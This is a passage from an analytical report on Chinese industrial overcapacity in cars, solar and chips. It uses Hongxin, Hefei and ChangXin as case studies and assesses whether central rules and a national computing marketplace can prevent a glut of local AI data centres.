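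Car sales in China fell sharply in 2026 because the government reduced its subsidies and consumers lacked confidence (Kok, 2026, *China's car sector seeking new stability amid headwinds*). Carmakers turned to foreign markets instead. They exported 6.14 million vehicles in the first half of the year, 66.8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Are China's soaring auto exports really the result of 'overcapacity'?* (Global Times, 2026).

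The Global Times editorial disputes that overcapacity explains these exports. That objection is fair for companies that earn a normal profit abroad. But plants were running at only 70.8 per cent of capacity in the middle of the export boom, so exports had not used up the spare capacity. *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China's Export Chaos* (Zhai, 2026) also reports that Chinese regulators have told carmakers to stop cutthroat competition overseas. The regulators would have had little reason to do so if all the exports were selling at profitable prices.

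According to Huxiu, most weak carmakers before 2025 held on until their cash ran out, but owners of weaker brands have since begun to exit earlier, selling assets while they can still get a reasonable price. Other carmakers are merging only part of their operations. *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Changan, one of Chongqing's main carmakers, began in September 2026 to combine planning, marketing, finance and other office work at its Avatr and Deepal brands while keeping both brands. This saves money but doesn't close any assembly lines.

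### Why weak firms stay open

TCL Zhonghuan, a solar wafer maker, reported that prices in its industry were moving within a narrow range around cash cost, which covers materials, power and wages but not machines or debts. As with the chip plant in the earlier example, the owner has little reason to stop production, so prices can stay this low for a long time without forcing anyone to close.

City governments have their own reasons to wait for other cities to close plants first. Suppose twenty cities each have a solar plant that loses 100 million yuan a year, and that if six closed, the other fourteen would break even. Every mayor would want the six closures to happen elsewhere. A city that closes its plant loses the jobs and tax revenue, and its banks and state firms have to write off what they lent. The benefit of higher prices goes entirely to the cities that kept their plants. Over one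 mayor's term, paying 100 million yuan a year to keep a plant open can look cheaper than closing it.

Local governments can also protect weak firms from competitors. TopAuto reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main magazine, criticised officials in 2025 for illicit subsidies, "blind" investment and barriers against companies from elsewhere. Zhai blames such local protectionism for the price war among carmakers. When a failing company keeps its plant and local customers, stronger companies have to cut prices to win sales that would have gone to them if it had closed.

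Carmakers fund part of a price war by paying their suppliers late. Those listed in Hong Kong collect from customers after an average of 34 days but pay suppliers after 165 days, 27 days later than five years ago, according to Huxiu. For a company that buys 100 billion yuan of parts a year, the extra 27 days keeps about 7.4 billion yuan in hand. That can keep a loss-making carmaker going for a while, but the gain is one-off, and the parts makers have to borrow or cut back in the meantime.

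Exports help weak firms survive longer. China's exports of solar modules rose from 154.8 GW in 2022 to about 236 GW in 2024, according to Damien Ma, although annual growth slowed from 34 to 13 per cent. They reached a monthly record of 68 GW in March 2026, which Ma attributes mostly to a one-off rush during an energy crisis in the Middle East. Sales on this scale also provoke tariffs and other barriers, which push the surplus back onto the domestic market.

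Carmakers have responded to that risk by building plants abroad, with a planned capacity of almost 7 million vehicles a year. Huxiu expects these plants to replace surplus capacity in China and lead to closures there. That is plausible, because a car built in Hungary for a Hungarian buyer is one fewer for a Chinese plant to export. A Chinese city that is counting on exports may therefore face serious competition from its own carmaker's foreign factories.

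Plants usually close when lenders stop refinancing their debts or when customers no longer want what they make. At the end of September, five of the 22 main solar companies had liabilities above 80 per cent of their assets, and one of them, Yijing, had liabilities greater than its assets. The loans that paid for the last expansion are now falling due, and some analysts expect more exits in the first half of 2027. New compulsory standards for energy use and efficiency, which take effect in January, should also force some older production lines to close.

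Capacity doesn't always shrink when a factory's owner goes bankrupt. Hefei backed a factory for the solar company LDK during an earlier boom. When LDK ran into trouble, Tongwei bought the factory in 2013 for 870 million yuan and used it to expand in solar cells. Because it bought the factory cheaply, Tongwei had lower costs to cover than competitors that had paid for new plants. In the first nine months of 2026, Tongwei lost 6.76 billion yuan, the most of any leading solar producer.

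### Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, started in 2017 in Wuhan's Dongxihu district. Its founders planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a foundry for advanced chips of 14 nanometres and below. A private company from Beijing held 90 per cent of the shares, and a state-owned firm from the district held the other 10 per cent.

The private owner was supposed to provide 1.8 billion yuan in capital but had paid in nothing, according to company records that Chinese journalists found. The district's firm had paid its full 200 million. According to the district government, the project had used 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. Nearly all of that must have come from public money, loans and contractors who worked before being paid.

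The founders had no record in making chips. They gained credibility by hiring Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive in 2019. His reputation was real, but it was not evidence that the majority owner had any money. Officials could have checked that in the company's registration records before they committed more of the district's money.

In July 2020 the district government admitted that Hongxin had a large funding gap and could stop at any time. By then the company had pledged its most valuable equipment, an unused lithography machine from the Dutch firm ASML, as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan from a local bank. The district took over in November 2020, and the following February the company told its remaining staff to leave. The buildings were still unfinished, and contractors had not been paid.

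Hongxin wasted a great deal of money but did not add to overcapacity, because it never had any working capacity. It closed within about three years, which is evidence against the third premise. The case mainly supports the first premise, because the district chose the project without evidence that its owner could pay for it or that it would have customers. A computing centre is harder to leave unfinished, because builders can buy its equipment ready-made, so it is more likely to fail after it opens.

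### Hefei

Hefei invests through city-owned companies. They buy shares in businesses that agree to build in Hefei, and can later sell the shares to fund other projects. In 2008 the city agreed to support a 17.5-billion-yuan screen factory for BOE, a Beijing display maker that was losing money. In 2009, two city-owned companies bought 3 billion yuan of BOE shares. The plant supplied screens to Hefei's television and computer makers, which the city had in mind as customers.

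In April 2020, when the electric-car maker Nio was short of cash, a group of investors led by Hefei agreed to put 7 billion yuan into its Chinese business for 24.1 per cent of the shares. Less than a year later, after a huge rise in Nio's share price, some of them sold 3.3 per cent of the business back to Nio for 5.5 billion yuan. The investors recovered most of their money because of stock-market enthusiasm for Nio, which went on to lose money every year through 2024.

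Hefei's largest risk was ChangXin, which makes working-memory chips known as DRAM. In 2016 private investors thought the project too risky, and the city took an 80 per cent stake in its first phase, according to *How China's 'Hefei model' spawned a chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan* (Cao, 2026). DRAM prices fell by about half between early 2022 and early 2023. *Patient Capital Pays Off* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ChangXin lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024.

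The global memory shortage quickly improved ChangXin's finances. The company had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025, but it expected a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026). Its shares rose 466 per cent on 27 July, their first day of trading, which gave it a market value of over 3.2 trillion yuan.

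Hefei's state firms held over 35 per cent of ChangXin, and analysts put their paper profit at more than 1 trillion yuan. At the offer price, the whole company was worth about 566 billion yuan and a 35 per cent stake about 198 billion. About 80 per cent of the stake's value was added in one day of trading. The city can't sell such a large holding without pushing down the price, and ChangXin's profits depend on memory prices, which have fallen sharply before.

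Even at a tenth of its first-day value, the stake would be worth about 110 billion yuan, three times ChangXin's total losses through the end of 2025. Hefei has also gained a chip industry. Xinhua counts more than 500 companies in the city's cluster, and their output rose from 18 billion yuan in 2016 to over 150 billion in 2025.

### Judging Hefei before it won

In 2023, Hefei's government was supporting ChangXin through huge losses while the price of the company's product fell by half. ChangXin then fit almost exactly critics' description of a firm that ought to close. Yuan Shuai of the China City Development Academy told Zhang that Hefei's most important decision was its refusal to retreat at that point. Cities with weaker projects can easily use the same argument to justify another year of support.

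People may study Hefei only because its projects survived. Suppose ten cities each put 20 billion yuan into a chip plant. Nine lose their whole investment, and the tenth ends up with a stake worth 250 billion. Together the cities have gained 50 billion, so the policy may look good to the central government, but the winner has no obligation to share its gain with the nine that lost. A mayor who copies the tenth city takes on a risk of loss that its success story doesn't show.

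Hefei's own record includes failures. Besides LDK, the city supported a plasma-screen plant shortly before that technology lost to liquid-crystal displays. A fair assessment would have to include those investments and every other city's chip projects, including Hongxin. The closest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who studied some 330 cities and found that those that joined an industry late gained less from supporting it.

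Hefei's success came from more than luck. ChangXin's founder, Zhu Yiming, had already built a successful memory-chip company, and ChangXin planned to sell a standard product in a large global market. Officials could check both points before the city invested in 2016, and Hongxin would have failed on at least the first. In 2019 ChangXin also bought patents and technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chipmaker, which helped it release its first product that year. But nobody in 2016 could have known that AI would make memory scarce ten years later, and without that shortage the city might still be waiting for a profit.

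### Technical success and financial return

| Project or industry | Technical result | Financial result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Cheap panels in huge volumes | Large losses for panel makers, profits for some suppliers | Losses narrowing, old plants still open |
| Electric vehicles | Over 65% of new car sales in China, with hybrids | Mixed | Sales falling at home and rising abroad |
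| Hongxin | None | Losses for the district, lenders and contractors | Closed |
| ChangXin | Fourth-largest DRAM capacity in the world | Very large paper gain for Hefei | Highly profitable during a shortage |

Solar installation costs have fallen by 88 per cent since 2010, according to Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, and the world had almost 3,000 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2025. Most of the benefit went to those who buy panels or use the electricity, including many outside China. Shareholders and lenders paid part of the cost.

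A national government can reasonably accept losses in exchange for cheap solar power, because cheap electricity helps the whole economy. A city has less reason to, since it pays for a failed factory itself while the benefits go mostly elsewhere. The latest losses also may not have been necessary. Solar costs had already fallen a long way before 2023, and the world could have had cheap panels with far less than twice the capacity it needed.

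### How well the comparison fits computing and chips

Surplus computing capacity is harder to export than surplus solar panels, because an operator with idle servers has to find foreign customers willing to run work in China, which depends on data laws and trust as well as price. Companies abroad do use Chinese AI models hosted in China, but this helps only the centres that the model makers rent from. Surplus computing is therefore more likely to push down prices at home.

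Excess computing capacity should also disappear sooner. If the machines in a group of centres are evenly spread in age and last five years, 40 per cent will still be working after three years without replacements. For chip plants that last 20 years, the figure would be 85 per cent. The third premise is therefore weaker for computing than for chips or cars, as long as cities don't replace machines that found no customers. They will have to make that decision within a few years of opening a centre, whereas a city with a half-empty car plant can wait much longer.

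Idle computing can also be useful to other local companies. Xinhua reports that the small centre in Lichuan uses its surplus capacity to help develop an AI model for tourism, drawing on data from over 20 million visitors a year. Cheap computing could lower costs for many businesses, much as cheap solar panels lower the cost of electricity. But the machines are often idle because businesses can't run their software on them, and even if the computing is almost free to businesses, the city still has to pay for it.

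The solar precedent fits chips better, particularly mature-node logic and silicon carbide. Producers can export these chips, their plants last for many years, and many cities support the same products. Silicon carbide has already had a similar price war. Large foundries such as SMIC are busy and profitable for now, but the leading solar companies were too until shortly before the slump.

The history of electric vehicles is the most relevant to Chongqing, because the city's carmakers are part of it and its chip plants depend on those carmakers. If Changan and its competitors move production abroad or merge more of their brands, local chipmakers will have to find other customers. Wuhan had Hongxin, but it also has the flash-memory maker YMTC, which resembles ChangXin and applied to list its shares in May 2026. YMTC's success would be very little evidence that the city's computing centres will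 succeed, because they sell to different customers and will need new machines long before a memory plant does.

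## How the central government tries to limit duplicate building

If Beijing can stop a glut before the machines arrive, an excess is unlikely to last, and the third premise of the warning fails. Central officials have several ways to block or move a project, and some work, but these mostly check who is building, where, and with which chips. Only the requirement for a signed purchase agreement comes close to checking whether a project has customers. Central officials also want far more computing power in total, which makes it harder for them to refuse a city that offers to build some.

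### The warnings of 2025

In July 2025 Xi Jinping told a conference on urban development that new local projects were always in the same few fields: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles (electric and plug-in hybrid cars). "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The People's Daily put the remarks on its front page. Xi also told cities to build on their own resources and avoid competing in the same industries, according to the text of the speech that Qiushi (2026) published the following January.

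On 29 August, Zhang Kailin of the NDRC promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune reported. Zhang was explaining the State Council's AI Plus guideline, issued that week. Within days, provinces had received both a 70 per cent target for the spread of AI and a request not to copy one another. Zhang didn't specify which part of the industry had too much investment, so any city could assume the problem lay elsewhere.

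Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's top economic official, followed in November with a People's Daily article about developing advanced industries "in light of local conditions" (He, 2025). He told provincial governments to stop duplicating high-tech projects, according to *China's vice premier warns of wasteful overlap in drive for tech leadership* (Li, 2025). In December Xi threatened to hold officials strictly accountable for reckless projects. His examples of wrongdoing included needlessly huge industrial parks and "fake construction kickoffs", according to Transport Topics' *Xi Warns Officials Against Superficial Economic Gains*.

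None of these statements forbids a particular project. The main published limit dates from 2024, and the NDRC tightened approvals in spring 2025, both before Xi's question. The measures that followed it were mostly unpublished. In November 2025 regulators told state-funded centres to use Chinese chips, which affects the type of machine but not the number. In July 2026 Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumours that the NDRC and the industry ministry had circulated guidance on which data centres local governments may build. If this guidance exists, people outside the government cannot easily check whether cities follow it, because even specialists in Chinese policy know of it only through rumours.

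### The rule for half-empty cities

The 2024 limit is one sentence in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centres from the NDRC and other agencies. A city should "in principle" plan no new clusters and no new large or very large data centres if equipment fills less than half of the total racks in its data centres that have been running for more than a year.

A city can get around the occupancy limit on planning large data centres by installing servers that nobody rents. Suppose 4,500 of a city's 10,000 racks hold equipment. At 45 per cent occupancy, the city can't plan another large centre. If a local state firm then puts servers into 600 of the empty racks, occupancy rises to 51 per cent and the limit no longer applies.

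The threshold is also low, so only cities with occupancy well below the national average have to stop building. The same agencies wanted that average to reach at least 60 per cent by the end of 2025, and it was 71.4 per cent in June 2026. The rule also can't prevent a city from building an unneeded first data centre, because a city without one has no occupancy rate.

The rule can also block a sensible project. A city may have many empty racks in old halls that lack the power and cooling for AI machines, while local companies wait for racks that can run them. The agencies partly allow for this by encouraging cities to replace old equipment, merge small centres and offset new capacity with closures. They also tell local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI centres in the central government's plans.

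### Approvals and window guidance

The NDRC went further in early 2025 with a national assessment of data centres. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), the NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Together with the 2024 rule on large centres, this left the government of a city with half-empty data centres little it could openly build.

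A person familiar with the assessment told Reuters that the NDRC would also require a computing purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate. A purchase agreement is much better evidence of demand than a full rack, but the NDRC hasn't published the thresholds. An agreement covering a fifth of a centre's capacity, for example, would fall far short of the 69 per cent rental that the B300 server bought in April 2026 needed to break even. A project manager at a server company said investors and local governments built without considering the market because they expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the computing. If such a buyer has no work to run on the machines, its agreement meets the NDRC's requirement without adding any demand.

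Reuters found that local governments cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times the 2023 rate. But state purchases for computing centres rose about tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so cancellations may not have risen relative to the amount of building. Many cancellations were probably due more to the slump in rents than to the NDRC, whose new scrutiny applied only to projects planned after March 2025.

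The purchase figures cover only part of the spending. Reuters later reviewed tenders and put state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021 at more than $100 billion, according to TechInformed.

Regulators often act through window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions to officials, banks or firms. It can be effective. After the November 2025 instruction on Chinese chips, Reuters reported that one project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips had stopped. But this is weak evidence that regulators can enforce rules that depend on future demand, because it is much easier to check which chips a centre has installed than to judge whether it will have customers in three years.

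### How cities get round the limits

In 2026, the Xinhua magazine *Outlook* found two common ways of adding computing capacity locally. Some local governments let a private company take the lead. The company builds part of the capacity, leases the rest and does some of the city's work to attract investors. Elsewhere, a local state firm buys servers and rents them to small businesses without building a computing centre. A manager at a state firm in eastern China told *Outlook* that renting out servers this way avoided window guidance (informal official instructions) and put less strain on the firm's cash. The firm also kept the chips as assets and helped the government attract companies.

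Both methods work because the restrictions apply to local governments and computing centres. Changing the name on the application, or buying the machines without the building, avoids the restrictions but adds just as much capacity. A hundred H200 servers at 2.45 million yuan each cost 245 million yuan whether they are installed in a new municipal centre or in rented racks.

Using rented racks is less wasteful than building an empty hall next to a half-empty one. Not every private company that leads a project is a front for the city, and one that invests its own money without a local guarantee has a strong reason to find customers first. The evasion is harmful when the paperwork shows a private investment but the city still carries the risk through promised purchases, loans or subsidies. *Outlook* doesn't estimate how many cities use these methods, so they could account for a small or large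 share of recent building.

Limits on subsidies are even looser. In 2024 the agencies promised to end local governments' electricity discounts for energy-intensive industries. Two years later Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, was offering subsidies for computing and electricity and seeking cheaper power. It had also set up a 2-billion-yuan investment fund and paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper. Officials in the Yangtze delta asked for central guidance on whether compute vouchers were necessary and how to run them, which suggests that there were no firm national limits.

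### Steering projects to the national hubs

Under the 2024 plan, developers of large new data centres should give priority to sites in the national hub nodes, and the hubs were to receive more than 60 per cent of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The layout now includes eight hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three zones where computing and electricity are planned together, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The priority for hubs favours Chongqing over Wuhan, which is outside them.

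Concentrating data centres makes sense where customers are close or connections are good. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres that serve companies including Huawei and JD.com, according to People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

But a rule about where to build doesn't limit how much gets built. Inner Mongolia, a hub, plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, and projects already in operation account for only 7.46 per cent of that, or about 55 billion yuan, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). In May 2026 the region had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing. If the rest of the money bought computing at the same rate, Inner Mongolia would end up with about 3,700 EFLOPS, well above the 2,592 that the whole country had in September.

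Much of this may never happen, since announced investments often shrink. The region also has better prospects than most. China Daily reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. These companies bring customers or are customers themselves. But the plan is so large that strong demand today is weak evidence that the later phases will fill. Trivium asks whether expansions like this will conflict with Beijing's orders against wasteful building. It learned of the 731 billion yuan from coverage of a May tour by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang to urge faster progress on Chinese computing technology.

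### A national market for spare computing

The central government also hopes to use machines that cities have already built. The industry ministry's 2025 plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards and national, regional and industry platforms by 2026. By 2028, most computing centres that sell to the public should be connected through those standards. Customers could then find and rent spare machines anywhere in China.

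An official design for the network, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, shows how this is meant to work. A computing centre registers with a regional node and receives a unique identifier, which the national node records. The centre then connects its systems through a standard interface. A customer tells the node how much computing and what sort of connection it needs, and the node's software searches for a match. The regional nodes also collect data on the machines, trading platforms and customers' workloads, and report it to the national node.

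Monitoring could be the most useful part. With reliable figures on hours rented and prices paid, the NDRC could refuse a new centre where similar machines nearby had no customers, instead of relying on rack counts. People's Daily Online reported in October 2026 that the national platform had achieved nationwide monitoring and coordination. But operators supply at least some of the information themselves. Shanghai's data bureau invited suppliers to join its platform in 2026 and asked them to report the type and amount of their computing power, according to its notice. A company with no spare machines gains little by joining, and if such companies stay out, the platform's figures would make the city's computing look idler than it is.

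The national marketplace had more than 10,000 business users, 200 service providers and 2,000 computing products by September 2026. Chongqing alone hopes to have more than 10,000 firms using computing by 2027. An engineer at CAICT said in 2025 that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. One provider can run many centres, so the number of providers doesn't show what share of centres has joined. Neither China Daily nor People's Daily Online reports how many machine-hours the marketplace has sold, which would be the best measure of whether it reduces idle computing capacity.

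The benefit of dispatch depends on which machines are idle. If a western centre has 100 servers and customers for only 40, a Shanghai company that needs 30 of the same kind could raise the centre's rented share from 40 to 70 per cent. A company that needs 10,000 closely connected Nvidia chips cannot use a list of small centres with other chips. Chen Yili, the CAICT engineer, expects the software to eventually hide such differences from users. Reuters' industry sources were more doubtful, because delay and chip incompatibility already keep many of these machines idle.

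The design for the nodes doesn't set fees, but fees could determine who benefits. If a node took 10 per cent of the rent, the fee on the older Huawei server described earlier, which rents for 13,500 yuan a month, would be 1,350 yuan, or more than a fifth of the 6,000 yuan left after running costs. The fee on an H200 server renting for 140,000 yuan would be 14,000 yuan, but only about a ninth of what is left after running costs. A uniform fee would therefore take the largest share of that remainder from the weakest centres, which most need the network. The companies that run nodes may also resell computing, so they could have a reason to send customers to machines on which they earn more.

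Taxes give eastern cities a reason to keep computing work local. If a Shanghai company rents 10 million yuan of computing from Inner Mongolia, it pays 600,000 yuan in VAT, which it deducts from the VAT it owes in Shanghai. The deduction reduces the city's revenue by up to 300,000 yuan, while the local share of the seller's VAT goes to Inner Mongolia. If the company rents from a centre in Shanghai, the city gains about as much from the seller's VAT as it loses from the buyer's deduction. In 2024 the agencies were still calling for a better way to share the benefits between eastern and western regions. They suggested that regions form pairs, or that an eastern city run its own computing base in the west, but gave no formula for dividing the revenue.

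### The June 2026 documents

An action plan that seven departments issued in June 2026 covers the platform economy, meaning business built around internet platforms. It is not the legal basis for this network, although it too runs to 2028 and mentions sharing computing power. In its explanation of the plan, the industry ministry says that platform companies should open their technology, data and computing to smaller firms, but it doesn't mention a national system for dispatching idle machines.

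The targets listed by Zhou Yuan of Xinhua don't include one either. They are at least 100 pilot projects, ten service platforms, 60 uses of AI services and three lists of resources that platforms will open up. The plan also encourages affordable token services for small firms, which might then get cheaper AI from large internet companies, but it doesn't guarantee customers for a county with an idle computing centre. USITO's *MIIT and Six Other Departments Release the Action Plan*, a notice from an American technology trade group, adds that many details await later rules and trials.

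A separate campaign from April 2026 is more relevant to spare machines. The industry ministry plans to test computing "banks" and "supermarkets" that would give small firms cheap and flexible access to computing power by the end of 2028, according to Cheng (2026), in *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs*. Cheng presents this as a response to a shortage, but less than a year earlier Reuters had described the planned network as a way to deal with a glut.

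There was also confusion over whether the network's budget was new. On 9 June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres, most of them to be run by state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom. The next day, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected that the figure dated from January 2025, when officials said new guidelines for data infrastructure would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years.

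Trivium is probably right that the amount isn't new, and adding the two figures to get 4 trillion would be a mistake. Bloomberg's sources may still have described something new, because their plan assigns the work to state telecoms companies, while the other figure is a forecast of spending by all investors. If those companies choose the sites and connect them from the start, they should duplicate less than dozens of cities would. They might also take customers from centres the cities have already built.

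Trivium calls the plan's 2 trillion yuan "peanuts", since it comes to about $60 billion a year while the largest American cloud companies will invest $760 billion in 2026. That is a good argument against expecting a national glut, but it is less reassuring about particular places. Inner Mongolia's plans alone equal 37 per cent of that sum, and Dongguan's island park would take another 5 per cent. Unless total spending goes far beyond the national figure, many local plans will fail to find money.

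### Building early to join the network

A network meant to use up spare capacity can encourage officials to build more. If a county expects the national platform to send it customers in 2028, it may want a centre ready by then so that it can join. If it waits, approvals might become stricter or other places might already have the customers. Officials who build early can also point to the network when asked who will use the machines.

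Past rules have favored projects that started early. The NDRC's tighter scrutiny in 2025 applied to projects planned after 20 March, so earlier ones avoided it. When regulators restricted foreign chips later that year, projects further along got a case-by-case review instead of an outright ban. An official could reasonably conclude that it is safer to start before the next rule arrives.

There is little direct evidence of this motive, but cities do value official status in the computing system. Jiujiang promotes its AI centre partly by pointing out that the city is a core provincial hub node and one of the first cities in a national trial of low-latency computing. A year after Xi's question, towns and counties were still competing for data centres, and Chen observes that the speed and scale of construction fit Beijing's wider push for technology.

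Building a centre early to secure a place in the network may be less valuable than local governments think. The design for the nodes sets no deadline for registration, and Shanghai called its 2026 invitation the first batch, which suggests that more will follow. Waiting also has a large advantage, because servers bought at the end of 2026 will be two years into a five-year life by the end of 2028. A county could prepare the land and power connection first, then buy servers once the network brings orders. Central officials could encourage this by promising not to give early centres preference.

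### Computing as an outlet for surplus power

Another reason for Beijing to keep building in the west is to use more wind and solar power. Damien Ma finds that the energy plan of June 2026 repeatedly refers to "computing power" and no longer mentions "data centres". Planners now treat computing power as a source of electricity demand and want to connect it directly to wind and solar plants. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions that waste the most renewable power because the grid can't take it all.

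This can benefit both industries when the data centres have customers. Wind and solar plants sell more power, and the data centres get cheap electricity. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so the B300 server in the earlier example would cost about 4,600 yuan a month to power there.

By the same figures, surplus power can't justify a centre without customers. An idle server uses much less electricity than a busy one, so it takes little of a nearby wind farm's surplus. Even a busy server uses only 4,600 yuan of power a month. If it cost 7 million yuan and lasts five years, it loses about 117,000 yuan of its value in the same month, about 25 times as much. Almost any other way of using the power would be cheaper, including batteries, new transmission lines or factories that would otherwise burn coal.

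Solar plants also produce their surplus around midday, and wind farms when the weather is right, but an expensive server has to earn revenue at all hours. If surplus power is available for eight hours a day, a server that runs only then can work at most a third of the time, less than half of the 69 per cent it needs to break even. Its operator must therefore buy ordinary grid power or use batteries for the other 16 hours. Some AI training can pause and restart, which helps the grid, but each pause reduces the servers' revenue.

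Xinjiang, where Chongqing plans to build its "token factory", also has a lot of wind and solar power that it can't use. Cheap electricity is a good reason to choose Xinjiang over Chongqing for work that customers have already ordered. But if planners treat the chance to use this spare power as demand for computing, they will move some of the overcapacity from power plants to data centres, where the equipment wears out much faster.
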